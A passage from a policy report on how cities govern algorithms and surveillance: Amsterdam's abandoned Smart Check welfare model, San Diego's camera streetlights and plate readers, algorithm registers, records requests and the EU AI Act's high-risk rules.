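- a comparison with caseworkers screening the same applications;
- who would make the decision, and what would happen if the results were unclear.

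A count of the applications would have shown at once that the pilot was too small to detect the difference in the invented example. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the city would need a little over 3,000 men and 3,000 women. De Koning wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's rate of about 400 applications a month, that would have brought the total to roughly 6,400, about enough. But he also wanted to keep refining the model, and every substantial change would have meant restarting the count.

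The city also needed a rule for what to do when results were unclear. Amsterdam treated doubt as a reason to stop. That is a reasonable default when a system adds a new risk, but less clearly reasonable when the system replaces people already known to be biased.

### When the politicians found out

City councillors learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials then planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, thought that using an algorithm to prevent fraud deserved a discussion. By then the team had been working on it for years, and she felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

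It is unclear when Groot Wassink first saw the bias tests of 2022. In its October letter, the executive promised to change the rules so that high-risk algorithms would need its approval, which suggests that officials could previously get far into such a project without asking all the aldermen. In early November, de Zwart advised both the city and the council to end the project. Groot Wassink announced his decision in the council chamber later that month.

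The council saw the final evaluation only afterwards. A committee discussed it in February 2024, and two parties, GroenLinks and D66, asked for a technical session, which was held in March. On 17 April the councillors agreed with the alderman's decision to stop using the model. They could have objected to that decision more easily than they could have prevented the model from being used in the first place. Open Research Amsterdam says the decision was in the council's hands, but the model had already been out of use for months by then.

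Officials also never told the council exactly what the project cost. When the journalists asked, the city estimated about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. That comes to roughly €330 per application in the pilot. IJmker recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

### Success, mistake or double standard

Amsterdam's defenders can say that its oversight worked. The city measured bias before it used the model on live cases, published what it was doing, asked critics for advice and gave up half a million euros' worth of work when the results were disappointing. De Koning had liked the project's scientific attitude, because the city wanted to see whether the model worked instead of insisting that it must. Stopping was also easy, because caseworkers could go back to their old procedure.

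But the alderman's explanation was partly political. He told the council that he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Elected government is supposed to restrain officials in this way, but here the restraint depended on one politician's judgement of what he could defend. A less cautious alderman could have read the same inconclusive evaluation and continued with the algorithm.

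De Zwart and the Participation Council thought the city should never have reached that point. Amnesty International (2023) similarly argues that experience has shown that it is almost impossible to develop unbiased algorithmic systems. De Zwart thought better testing could not solve the problem, because he doubted that a government has the right to judge people by patterns in other people's past behaviour. The outcome of the pilot does not prove him right, because his objection would have been just as strong if the model had passed every test.

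His practical warning that reweighting could leave hidden unfairness was better supported, since it did leave parents worse off. The Participation Council had also warned of discrimination before the first test. Algorithm Audit's commission, whose members included the ombudsman for the Amsterdam region, was more permissive in the month the city stopped the algorithm, but it too would allow such scoring only under strict conditions.

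Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected to the decision because much of de Zwart's criticism applied equally to caseworkers, who also judge applicants by patterns they have seen before. Going back to caseworkers was a choice with its own biases, although the city did not present it as one. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits AI systems, asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than people and noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically.

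A stricter standard for the model has some justification, because a model applies the same error to every applicant, while caseworkers differ from one another, and because a city can reject a model before anyone depends on it. These are reasons for caution about the model, but they do not excuse leaving a measured bias in the existing process. Van der Vliet did not excuse that bias either, and said the Participation Council had always maintained that the old system discriminated.

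Berkers and Chen therefore seem right about the inconsistency, but that does not mean the city should have kept Smart Check. It could have stopped the model and used the same tests to improve its caseworkers' decisions.

### What Amsterdam has done since

The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but, by the summer of 2025, had postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because every person has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application. He also planned a pilot that would add random checks to those that staff carry out in response to warning signs.

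The random checks are more promising than the review by a second employee, who checks decisions one at a time and so cannot correct an unfair selection. Rotterdam's consultants could not correct one either. Random checks would show how often each group's cases contain errors, regardless of whom staff suspect, and the city could compare those rates with how often staff choose to investigate each group.

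Complaints are no substitute, because an applicant sees only her own case and cannot know whether people like her come under suspicion more often. According to the same letter, there were 301 complaints about how staff had treated people from 2021 to 2023, but only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in their description.

The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 because an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Until a new arrangement was ready, the city would consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

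Bodaar told the journalists in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city does use simpler software to help grant benefits and tax relief. The Algorithm Register's *Application form Bbz* describes an online form for self-employed people who need assistance. A decision tree can award the benefit automatically, and an employee handles any application that needs further investigation. The register's *Discharge advice tool* describes another tool, used since July 2025, that picks out applications that qualify for relief from municipal taxes. An employee makes the final decision.

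These tools identify people whose applications the city can approve, whereas Smart Check identified people to investigate. A mistake can still do harm, for instance if someone has to repay an automatic award. De Zwart had suggested going further and building an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Neither tool does that, because both start from an application.

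## How San Diego approved camera streetlights and tried to switch them off

San Diego had more trouble switching off its camera streetlights than Amsterdam had ending its welfare pilot, after which caseworkers went back to their old procedure. The San Diego city council approved the streetlights in 2016 as part of an energy-saving project, and the police began using the video two years later. In September 2020 the mayor ordered staff to shut off access, but the cameras kept recording because they shared a power supply with the lamps and the company that ran the software wanted the city to pay its bill first. San Diego then passed a law requiring the council's approval for surveillance technology. The council approved new cameras under that law in 2023 and withdrew its approval in November 2026.

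### An energy project with cameras

In the City of San Diego's *Request for Council Action* (2016), the Environmental Services Department asked to borrow $30,273,755 from a finance arm of General Electric (GE) to fit about 14,000 streetlights with efficient LED lamps and remote controls. The department expected to save $2.4 million a year on electricity and to repay the loan with those savings and rebates. Its summary for the council listed better light, longer-lasting lamps and easier maintenance among the benefits, but did not mention cameras.

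The savings fell slightly short of the cost, even on the staff's own figures. The estimated schedule had the city paying GE $32.4 million over 13 years, including interest. Against that stood

*savings and rebate = 13 × $2.4 million + $0.3 million = $31.5 million*

The project would therefore lose about $0.9 million unless electricity prices rose or the city found more rebates. La Prensa San Diego's *SD Adds 3,200 Surveillance Cameras Within New Street Light Program* reports that about $9 million of the price was for sensor units, the software that analysed their data and a one-year licence. Excluding interest, the energy savings would have covered the purchase in about 9 years without that $9 million, instead of nearly 13.

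Each sensor unit had cameras, a microphone and weather instruments. GE's software turned the recordings into anonymous data, such as the size, speed and direction of a passing vehicle, to help the city plan streets and direct drivers to free parking. The raw video stayed on the unit for five days before new video replaced it.

City officials and their critics later disagreed about what the council had known. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) notes that the ordinance, which members approved unanimously on 13 December 2016, listed "public safety" among the uses of the poles. A price schedule attached to the contract also described a service that gave access to photos and video, but members could have found that line only by reading the exhibits to a long contract.

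The council voted unanimously for the project again the following July. Four council offices told La Prensa San Diego that staff had not mentioned the cameras when briefing them. The programme's manager first told the newspaper that the units did not capture video, but a city spokesman corrected her.

### From traffic data to police evidence

The police made their first request for footage in August 2018, after a killing downtown. Seven months later, they issued a written procedure for using the cameras. By January 2020 they had requested footage in more than 200 investigations. The City Attorney's list of crimes included 44 homicides or attempted homicides, but also 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping. Some footage cleared people. In one fatal crash, it showed that a man whose wife had died was not at fault, although the other driver had blamed him.

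The council had not voted on police use of the cameras. By the summer of 2020 the cameras had been controversial for more than a year, and Voice of San Diego reported that police had searched the footage at least 35 times for evidence against people accused of crimes during the Black Lives Matter protests.

The location of the cameras was also contentious. The City Attorney's Office said staff had chosen the sites solely for their value in planning. But according to Voice of San Diego, the city had spent $2.9 million in federal anti-poverty grants on the rollout, and justified this by putting cameras in low- to moderate-income neighbourhoods. Both accounts could be true of different poles, but the claim that sites were chosen solely for planning seems too strong.

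Estimates of how much the cameras helped differed by source. Ubicquia, a Florida company that bought the technology in May 2020, said they had helped solve more than 380 violent crimes. The police had logged at least 392 searches, for crimes of all kinds. Investigators had marked 29 per cent of these searches as unhelpful, and another 16 per cent had not led to charges. Some of the remaining searches, about 216 in all, were in cases that were still open.

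### Why the cameras stayed on

By 2020 the project was also in financial trouble. NBC 7 San Diego's *Memo Reveals Huge Cost Overruns For San Diego's 'Smart Streetlights'* described an internal February memo about cost overruns, lax supervision and poorly trained staff. The contract expired in June, and the city asked Ubicquia to turn everything off.

Ubicquia's chief executive, Ian Aaron, replied on 1 July that the company had stopped the traffic and environmental data but would keep the cameras on for the police, free of charge. Mayor Kevin Faulconer accepted. The council had bought the system to save energy and plan streets, but it became only a police tool without a vote.

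That summer the council refused to fund the programme, and members insisted on a surveillance law before any new contract. Faulconer, who according to Smart Cities Dive blamed the council for stalling on that law, ordered staff to cut off access on 9 September. Emails described by Voice of San Diego show how far they got:

1. Staff could not cut the power without turning off hundreds of streetlights.
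2. AT&T disconnected the units, so that no data could reach the city's online storage.
3. Ubicquia cancelled the city's login details and cut the software service to the units.
4. On 14 September a city manager asked Ubicquia to reduce the storage time from five days to zero. Aaron declined until the city paid for the previous year.

A proposed new contract put that bill at $771,480. Aaron offered to write a software switch, but said the units had not been designed for one and reminded officials that they had no agreement in place. A month after the mayor's order, the cameras were still recording, and only Ubicquia could decrypt the video.

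The order achieved its main purpose of stopping the police from using the footage, but the city could not stop the recording. Residents had to trust a company that was in a dispute with the city not to use the video.

Ten months earlier, the City Attorney's Office had said that San Diego could stop keeping video without buying out the contract in two ways, one of which was to set the storage time to zero. It cited Portland, Oregon, which used the same equipment and kept no video. The office was right that the contract did not require San Diego to store anything. But the city needed the supplier to change the setting, and by September 2020 it had not paid the supplier's bill and the two had no contract.

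### What an off switch needs

A city that wants to turn off a streetlight camera needs a way to cut the camera's power without affecting the lamp. It can test this on one pole before accepting the rest.

A city also needs a contract that still works during a dispute with its supplier. Under the draft agreement in the 2016 council papers, GE could suspend its services if San Diego paid late. The city could end a service early only if it was not in breach of the contract and paid a fee. Suppliers need some protection from customers who don't pay, but these terms gave San Diego the least power when it was most likely to want to leave. A better contract would require the supplier to stop recording within a fixed number of days of a written order, at a price agreed in advance. The supplier would have to do this even during a dispute over money, after the contract expired or after a sale to another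 company.

Under the draft agreement, San Diego would own the raw recordings, but GE would have a permanent licence to use them as far as the law allowed. If the city left because GE had made the product worse, GE would not have to remove the recordings from its systems. To control its data in practice, a city needs not only to own it but also to hold the encryption keys, set the storage time itself and have an outsider confirm any deletion.

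Finally, the services that depend on the system need a fallback. Streets must stay lit, detectives need other sources of evidence, and planners need another way to count traffic. San Diego's planners lost their data in June 2020, more than two months before the police lost access to the video.

A city that switches off sensors temporarily also needs to budget for maintaining them. Wray (2023) reported in *San Diego City Council backs the return of smart streetlights* that by 2023 San Diego could not reactivate its old sensors because it had stopped maintaining them.

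None of this would have cancelled the debt. The San Diego County Grand Jury (2022), a citizens' panel that examines local government, complained that the city was still paying about $2.3 million a year for unused equipment. It exaggerated, because the loan also paid for lamps that worked. The city's budget analyst attributed $11.8 million to the cameras. About a third of the cameras had never worked properly, and the last loan payment is due in July 2032.

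### The surveillance ordinance

The council created a Privacy Advisory Board in April 2022. That summer the council unanimously advanced the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology Ordinance, known as TRUST, a week after the grand jury urged the city to consider bringing the cameras back. The law requires approval for equipment the city already owns as well as new purchases, and it covers many other technologies besides streetlights, including police robots and vehicle trackers.

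For a new technology, the process works as follows:

1. The department prepares an impact report and a use policy, which set out who will have access to the data, how long the city will keep it and who else may receive it.
2. The Privacy Advisory Board reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, which the council can reject.
3. The council votes on whether to allow the use.
4. It votes separately on the contract.
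5. Each year it reviews the technology and can change or cancel its approval.

The workload soon caused problems, and NBC 7 San Diego reported a three-year extension for reviewing surveillance technologies.

New streetlight cameras and licence plate readers were the first technologies to complete the process. A plate reader records the plate number of every passing car with the time and place, so police can search for where a car has been. The 2019 police procedure had banned plate readers from the old streetlights to protect privacy. In March 2023 the police proposed putting them on 500 new streetlights.

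According to the City of San Diego's *Smart Streetlight Program to Enhance Public Safety Moves Forward*, the police presented the plan at nine community meetings and answered more than 100 questions and requests for information. KGTV's *San Diego City Council approves use of 'smart streetlights'* reported that on 1 August the council approved the cameras by 7 votes to 2 and the plate readers by 6 to 3. In November the council approved a five-year contract with Ubicquia, which in 2020 had refused to reduce the storage time. Flock Safety supplied the plate readers.

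The new cameras again drew power from the streetlights, this time through a Ubicquia device that Kurrant's *San Diego PD's Controversial Smart Streetlight Project* describes as a managed switch. Such a device might be able to disconnect a camera and leave the lamp on, but the city would still need the right to have the camera disconnected.

### How the council changed its mind

In late 2025 the Privacy Advisory Board recommended that the police stop using the plate readers unless they adopted dozens of new rules. According to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025), the police agreed to accept or consider most of the rules. That December the council voted 5 to 3 to keep the readers, and a majority supported the contract again in June 2026.

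Support weakened in the autumn. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the plate readers several times, said they were frightening immigrants who feared federal agents would use them. Two men sued over what they said was a wrongful arrest after a plate search, and a third said a mistaken identification had led police to shoot him. No court had yet ruled on these claims. In October a council committee backed cancelling the use policy, asking the mayor to end the contract, and amending the ordinance to ban plate readers, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council committee moves to end Flock contract*.

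Then a Voice of San Diego reporter revealed that the police had used the readers to investigate one of their own officers. They suspected him of a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim he had met on duty. They tracked her car as well as his, although they did not suspect her of any crime. The police confirmed that they had used plate data in at least six internal investigations, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

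The council brought its annual review forward from December to 16 November. It voted unanimously to withdraw permission for the plate readers and 5 to 2 to withdraw it for the streetlight cameras. Mayor Todd Gloria had promised not to use his veto. The council would have needed six votes to override him, one more than it had for the cameras.

The police lost their authorisation, but KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) reports that the cameras will stay up until the city and Flock formally agree on their removal. The cameras are also physically connected to equipment covered by Ubicquia's contract. The city therefore needed its suppliers' cooperation to carry out the decision, as it had after Faulconer's order six years earlier.

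### Does a vote before purchase give control?

San Diego's council also voted before the 2016 purchase, and the loan needed a two-thirds majority. That vote gave members little control over the cameras because most apparently did not know what they were buying. The ordinance improved on this by making departments describe the technology and giving the council a regular chance to reverse itself. Members used that chance in November 2026, two years before the contract was due to end.

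The council still depended on the police for information. The police reported that the new cameras had helped solve 941 cases, make 706 arrests and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. These totals do not show how many cases detectives would have solved anyway, or how many searches found nothing, which the 2020 log had at least partly shown.

The council also did not know about the internal investigations. Councilman Sean Elo-Rivera asked the police chief, Scott Wahl, why nobody had told members that the police could track people who were not suspected of a crime. Wahl said he did not know. The department denies misusing the readers and says it audits every search weekly. Like Chicago's reviews of camera evidence, such audits can catch violations of the rules but cannot show whether the rules themselves are bad.

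The police procedure for the old streetlights had already allowed the chief to approve the use of footage in internal affairs investigations. A member who remembered this rule could have asked in 2023 whether it would also apply to plate readers, and whether such investigations could include tracking a witness or victim.

Council members also had little time. In December 2025 they considered 54 police use policies in one sitting of nearly six hours, including public comment, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). That averages less than seven minutes per policy. They approved 52 unanimously, and the two disputed ones presumably took most of the evening. The San Francisco Office of the Controller similarly concluded in its *Surveillance Technology Report* (2025) that the city's 2019 law does not allow it to match oversight to risk.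 A short review for low-risk equipment would leave councils more time for systems that record everyone who passes.

The police have a fair complaint about delay. If cameras help to solve murders, waiting for approval could leave some unsolved, and the 2023 review took nearly eight months. But about 38 months passed between Faulconer's order and the new contract. The police did not propose the new system during the first 30 months, and the city spent much of that time writing the law. A city that already has such a law can avoid that delay.

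New uses are harder to control. The council could forbid any purpose not listed in the use policy until it votes to add that purpose. This rule would be easier to apply because the police have already removed "other" from the list of reasons an officer can give for a plate search. But an officer can still choose an approved reason for an unapproved search, so someone outside the department would have to compare a sample of searches with the case files.

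### What the council could have asked in 2016

Sanfilippo and Frischmann, in *A Proposal for Principled Decision-Making*, list more than twenty questions for cities to answer before they buy or deploy such systems. They think cities too often treat a device as a self-contained answer to one problem. For example, weight sensors and cameras can both detect free spaces in a car park, but cameras collect far more information about the drivers, and somebody may later use it for another purpose.

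Several of their questions would have been useful to San Diego's council in 2016:

| Question, in short | What the council papers offered | What a full answer needed |
|---|---|---|
| What are the alternatives? | lamps, controls and sensors as one project | the cost of the lamps without the sensors |
| What data will it generate, and who can see it? | photos and video, mentioned in a price schedule | five days of street video that police could request |
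| Is function creep likely? | "public safety" in a list of uses | whether police could use the video, and for which crimes |
| Who controls the supporting infrastructure? | GE's right to suspend services over late payment | the shared power supply and the supplier's control of storage |
| How will the city judge success? | $2.4 million a year in energy savings | a target for the traffic data as well |

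Function creep means using a system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. If asked in 2016, staff might truthfully have said they expected none, since the police did not discuss using the cameras until a year and a half later. The council would have gained more by making the answer binding. If staff said the cameras were for traffic, the ordinance could have forbidden any other use without a new vote.

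Sanfilippo and Frischmann reject the objection that all this slows cities down. They want some decisions to be slower, and they argue that the work speeds up later decisions because the city does not have to start again each time. That is plausible for questions about power supplies and data ownership, whose answers change little between purchases. It is less convincing for function creep, since the 2023 review was long and public, yet the council did not learn of the internal investigations from it.

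The questions do not require specific answers, so a council could work through the whole list and buy the cameras anyway. San Diego's council might well have done so, since a later council approved cameras knowing what they were. The list also has no question about how the city would stop using the system. A council could add one and ask the supplier to show, before the final payment, that it can turn off a camera and delete its video while the lamp on the same pole stays lit.

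## What records requests and algorithm registers reveal

San Diego's council could question the police about plate readers because a city law required the police to present them. Where no such law exists, a resident can use a public records law to request city documents on how a system works. In some cities, she can also check an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms a government uses. Records requests in the United States have mostly failed to produce useful answers. The registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki are much easier to consult, but they contain more about a system's purpose than about the numbers that determine whom it affects. The European Union's AI Act will require some disclosure, but not before December 2027.

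### Forty-two requests

Before she criticised Boston's school-bus contest, Ellen Goodman tested American records laws with another law professor, Robert Brauneis. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman (2018) filed 42 requests with local and state governments in 23 states, asking for essential information about six predictive programs. They picked widely used, well-reviewed programs, so a few obscure or badly run products cannot explain the results. Companies had built some of the programs, and others came from non-profit organisations or from partnerships between universities and business.

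The two wanted to find out what policy judgements each program contained, and whether it was useful and fair. In almost every case, the governments did not supply enough information to answer these questions.

Over-broad trade secrecy claims were part of the problem. A trade secret is information that a business takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors do not have it. But Brauneis and Goodman argue that valid trade secrets are not the main obstacle, because people can usually judge a program without seeing its code.

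The scoring code of Amsterdam's Smart Check does little more than add up points, so a resident would learn almost nothing from it about whom the city investigates. She would learn much more from the table of points, the source of the training cases and the error rates. The city chose the threshold and ran the tests, so no supplier could plausibly claim the threshold or the test results as a trade secret. The points would be harder to publish if a company had worked them out at its own expense, since a competitor could copy them. A city would then have to decide before buying whether to accept a score whose points it could not publish.

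A more basic obstacle is that the record may not exist. Records laws generally give access to documents an agency already has, and do not require officials to record why they chose a number. In Chicago, even the inspector general's report attributed the 2.9-second yellow light only to "the City", and a driver filing a records request would have been unlikely to learn more.

Brauneis and Goodman therefore want governments to record what an algorithm is meant to achieve, how they put it into use and how they checked that it works. They list eight types of information the records should contain. This is probably the most useful of their remedies, because it costs little and helps the agency as well as the public. But the records can still be vague. Boston had a written policy of optimising "the district's criteria", which gave parents no information about a 7:15 start.

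They also want contractors to tell the agency enough about how they developed the algorithm, because officials cannot release or explain information they never received. Wisconsin found this when its highest court asked how COMPAS took gender into account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* suggests that governments use purchasing to get this information, either by weighing a bidder's openness alongside its price or by making the contract conditional on sharing data. The essay acknowledges that these approaches have drawbacks. One is presumably that a small city has little bargaining power, since a supplier can do without its business. A supplier would find it harder to refuse a group of cities that adopted the same clause together.

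Brauneis and Goodman ask agencies and courts to treat trade secrecy as a limited exception to disclosure, as the law already does. That would not stop officials from withholding records about police technology under law enforcement exemptions. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), a study of records laws and court cases on smart-city equipment, found that officials regularly rely on exemptions, often citing law enforcement, even in states that define a public record broadly.

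People also can't request records about a system they don't know exists, and no court can remove that limitation. Even the journalists who tested Rotterdam's welfare model got its training data only because the city made a mistake.

### The first registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers on 28 September 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi called them the first of their kind in the world. Each entry was to explain what a system did, which data its developers had trained it on, how the city had checked it for bias and other risks, and how staff used it. It also named the department and person responsible and gave a way to send comments.

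The first systems on the registers were fairly harmless. *Helsinki and Amsterdam launch AI registers to detail city systems* (Wray, 2020) reports that Helsinki began with chatbots that recommended books or answered questions about health and parking, and with software that managed library stock. Amsterdam listed a system for checking parked cars, another that sorted residents' complaints, and a third that helped decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. This last system did involve suspicion of particular people.

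The registers were also short. *Public AI Registers*, the white paper that introduced the idea (Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio, 2020), counted more than thirty AI projects in the two cities. In 2021 Helsinki's register had five entries and Amsterdam's had three. The registers covered roughly a quarter of the projects at best, though some of those projects may not have been in use.

Meeri Haataja, who ran the company that built both registers, told the AI newsletter The Batch that city agencies were taking part voluntarily to build trust. Amsterdam's head of public technology promised that the register would eventually include all the city's algorithms, according to Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI*.

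What a complete register includes depends on how the city defines an algorithm. Amsterdam's definition covers software that uses data analysis, statistics or self-learning to make predictions or decisions or to give advice. San Francisco's parking rule would probably qualify, though it is only a table of price changes. A register limited to machine learning would leave it out, along with many other rules that cost residents money.

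### One entry, field by field

The Netherlands now also has a national register, where municipalities and other public bodies describe their systems in a standard form. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register is longer than many and falls under "impactful algorithms".

| Field | What the entry provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Status and dates | out of use, ended September 2023 | the starting date and the reason for stopping |
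| Contact | a general address for questions about algorithms | who approved the model |
| Goal and impact | fewer needless investigations, fewer debts, affordable benefits | how much improvement the city wanted |
| Considerations | claims that the model is fairer and more accurate than current practice | the figures behind the claims |
| Human intervention | three employees in turn, with training against over-reliance | how often they overrule the model |
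| Risk management | the names of four assessments | the risks that remained |
| Data | address, housing, earlier benefits, assets, income | the full list of 15 characteristics and their points |
| Technical design | the claims about fairness and accuracy again | the type of model, the threshold, the error rates |

A welfare applicant can learn from the entry that a flag does not decide her case and that the model uses data about her assets, which gives her a reason to check the city's record of them. The entry also links to the data protection assessment, which has more detail. *The map is not the territory* (2025), a workshop paper, calls registers "transparency gateways", and this entry fits that description.

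She cannot learn how close she came to the threshold, or whether the model makes more mistakes about people like her. The entry says that the model treats groups more equally than current practice does on "almost all" sensitive characteristics, but it does not list the exceptions.

A claim that a model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do can be true and still mislead if it comes without numbers. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flag 10 of every 100 women and 6 of every 100 men, while a model wrongly flags 30 women and 27 men. The gap between the sexes narrows from 4 to 3, but the total number of people wrongly flagged rises from 16 to 57. Smart Check's entry also claims that the model leads to fewer needless investigations, again without giving figures. The error rates of both the model and the caseworkers for each group would have let readers check both claims.

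The entry is also out of date. Amsterdam last changed it on 10 September 2025, almost two years after the alderman had stopped the project, but it still describes the 2023 pilot in the present tense and says a decision will follow when the pilot ends. It also still includes the claim that the model picks out applications better than a member of staff can. Someone who relied on the register alone would know that the city no longer uses Smart Check, but given that claim, they might not understand why.

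### Watching the algorithms, or reading about them

Floridi hoped that registers would help people see AI as an ordinary public utility. He argued that if residents could watch the systems, they could also determine how the systems behaved. His argument relies on the feedback channel and the named official, because people who can only read about a system have no influence over it.

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) argued that this was premature and possibly harmful. Both had done fieldwork in the Netherlands, and their best evidence was what they knew the two registers left out. Neither register had entries on welfare or law enforcement, where algorithms had done some of the worst damage. Amsterdam's entry on parking covered the city's own scanning cars but not those that companies drove through the same streets. Another entry described a crowd-monitoring experiment but didn't mention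 that the police had tested facial recognition in the same places.

Amsterdam also removed two entries from the register's main page during 2021. One described a gait-recognition system the city had used to enforce the 1.5-metre distance rule during the pandemic. The description was still elsewhere on the website, but Cath and Jansen could not find out why the city had removed it from the main page.

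They call the result "ethics theater". A city displays its chatbots, people come to regard municipal AI as harmless, and nobody asks whether the city should be using the more dangerous systems. They add that a partial register may widen the gap between what a city knows and what its residents know. That claim is a little too strong, since an honest entry about parking doesn't reduce what anyone knows, but it would be true of readers who mistook the register for a complete list.

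Cath and Jansen also expected that the most sensitive systems would probably never appear in a register. Smart Check's entry is evidence against that prediction, because it covers the sort of welfare system they had in mind. The entry better supports their complaint about challenge. It sets out the city's arguments for the model at length but does not mention that the Participation Council had advised Amsterdam to abandon it.

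Later research has found some value in registers, though not the value Floridi expected. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that public organisations disclose information selectively, and that neither watchdog groups nor oversight authorities currently find the registers useful. Ordinary residents, who have less time and expertise, are unlikely to find them more useful. But Nieuwenhuizen also found that registers may discipline the organisations themselves, and concluded that they are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

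Compiling a register can help a city supervise its own algorithms. Rotterdam's auditor had found that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, and a city needs such a list before it can supervise them all. An official filling in the form may also notice that nobody has done an impact assessment. The national register publicly marks blank fields as "Field not filled in". In April 2026 one entry, for software that tests advisory reports automatically, showed this under impact assessment, though the system was still in development and the assessment may have come later. Compact's *Beyond transparency* likewise recommends registers to organisations as a tool for managing their own risks.

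Elected councils have made little use of the information. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) concluded that the conditions for democratic control of AI were insufficient at every level, from the national parliament to the municipal council. *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work* (Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues, 2025) describes political discussion of digital welfare in Dutch local government as surprisingly limited, despite evidence of digital welfare's harms.

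Registering an algorithm cannot make councillors debate it, but a council could require officials to send members every new high-impact entry. The Dutch registration form has a status for systems in development. If Amsterdam had had such a rule and had registered Smart Check when design began in 2019, members would have heard of the model about four years earlier than they did and could have debated whether to build it.

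### Which city systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and an annex lists the uses that qualify. The most important for cities is evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. The annex also includes assigning pupils to schools, recruiting and managing staff, identifying people remotely by their faces, and serving as safety components in road traffic and in water or electricity supply.

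Dutch welfare models are therefore the clearest case in this field. The Act exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people, as the models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam did. A city therefore can't claim the exemption for such a model by arguing that it only selects files and a person decides. The city could still dispute whether choosing someone for a re-examination counts as evaluating eligibility.

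It is less clear whether the Act's high-risk rules cover traffic signals. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text of the Act's recent amendments. Under them, software that a city uses solely for purposes such as "performance optimisation" or "service efficiency" is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Surtrac leaves the yellow light and the minimum green to the ordinary signal controller, so a similar program in a European city would probably escape the high-risk rules, and pedestrian waiting times would remain a local matter.

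Several other systems would probably fall outside as well. The list includes software that assigns children to schools but not software that decides when those schools open. San Francisco's price table may not count as AI under the Act, which is aimed at systems that infer their outputs rather than follow rules written entirely by people. The Act concentrates on decisions that can seriously harm one person and barely addresses settings that place a smaller burden on each of thousands of people.

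### What cities will have to do

A city that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it and keep its logs. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. A city that built its own system, as Amsterdam did, takes on the supplier's duties too.

Public bodies have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most high-risk systems. It covers:

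- how the city will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the city will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The city sends the results to the national supervisory authority but does not need its approval. The amendments in the Future of Life Institute's text let a city reuse parts of its data protection assessment and require the EU's AI Office to produce a standard questionnaire. This will save work but may also encourage cities to treat the assessment as another form to fill in.

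The city must then register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. If the supplier has not registered the system, the city may not use it. Mandatory registration corrects the main weakness of the early municipal registers, where departments could choose what to list. But entries on policing and border control go into a section closed to the public, so the public still will not see part of what Cath and Jansen found missing in Amsterdam. Infrastructure systems, including those for traffic, go into national registers instead, and cities do not have to carry out the rights assessment for them.

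The EU database should give residents a better account of the risks than Smart Check's entry does, but it may not include the threshold, the weights or who approved them. Suppliers will have to give the city accuracy figures, including figures for particular groups where appropriate, which is close to what Brauneis and Goodman wanted contractors to do. Residents may still have to file a records request to see those figures, but the city will have them to release.

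The recent amendments also removed two items from the registration form for suppliers who claim that a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules. One was a short summary of their reasons. The public will be able to see which exemption a supplier relies on, but not the argument that a critic would want to test.

The amendment also lets a city, under strict conditions, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to check an AI system it has bought for bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for suppliers of high-risk systems. The city must show that the processing is strictly necessary and delete the data afterwards. But the amendment explicitly creates no duty to test, so a city can still choose not to find out whether its system is biased.

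### The postponement

Cities were due to start on all this on 2 August 2026. The amendments came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline, and postponed the date for the uses in the annex to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Union (2026) said it made the change because technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up supervision, and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

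The new date applies to the parts of the Act that define high-risk systems and set out the duties of suppliers and users. The article on registration is in a different part, which the amendment does not mention. But that article applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice cities will probably not have to register them before December 2027 either.

Systems already in use get longer to comply. If a city introduces a welfare model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it has until 2 August 2030, so people could be subject to the model for more than two and a half years before anyone has to assess its effect on their rights. If the city significantly changes the design in 2028, the duties apply from then. The rule gives cities time to deal with old software, but also a reason to launch early and put off improvements.

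The case for delay is strongest for suppliers, who would otherwise have had to prove that their products met unfinished standards. It is weaker for the human rights assessment, because a city can assess whom a model might harm without a technical standard. Amsterdam reports completing such an assessment for Smart Check years before the Act would have required one. Data protection law still applies during the delay.

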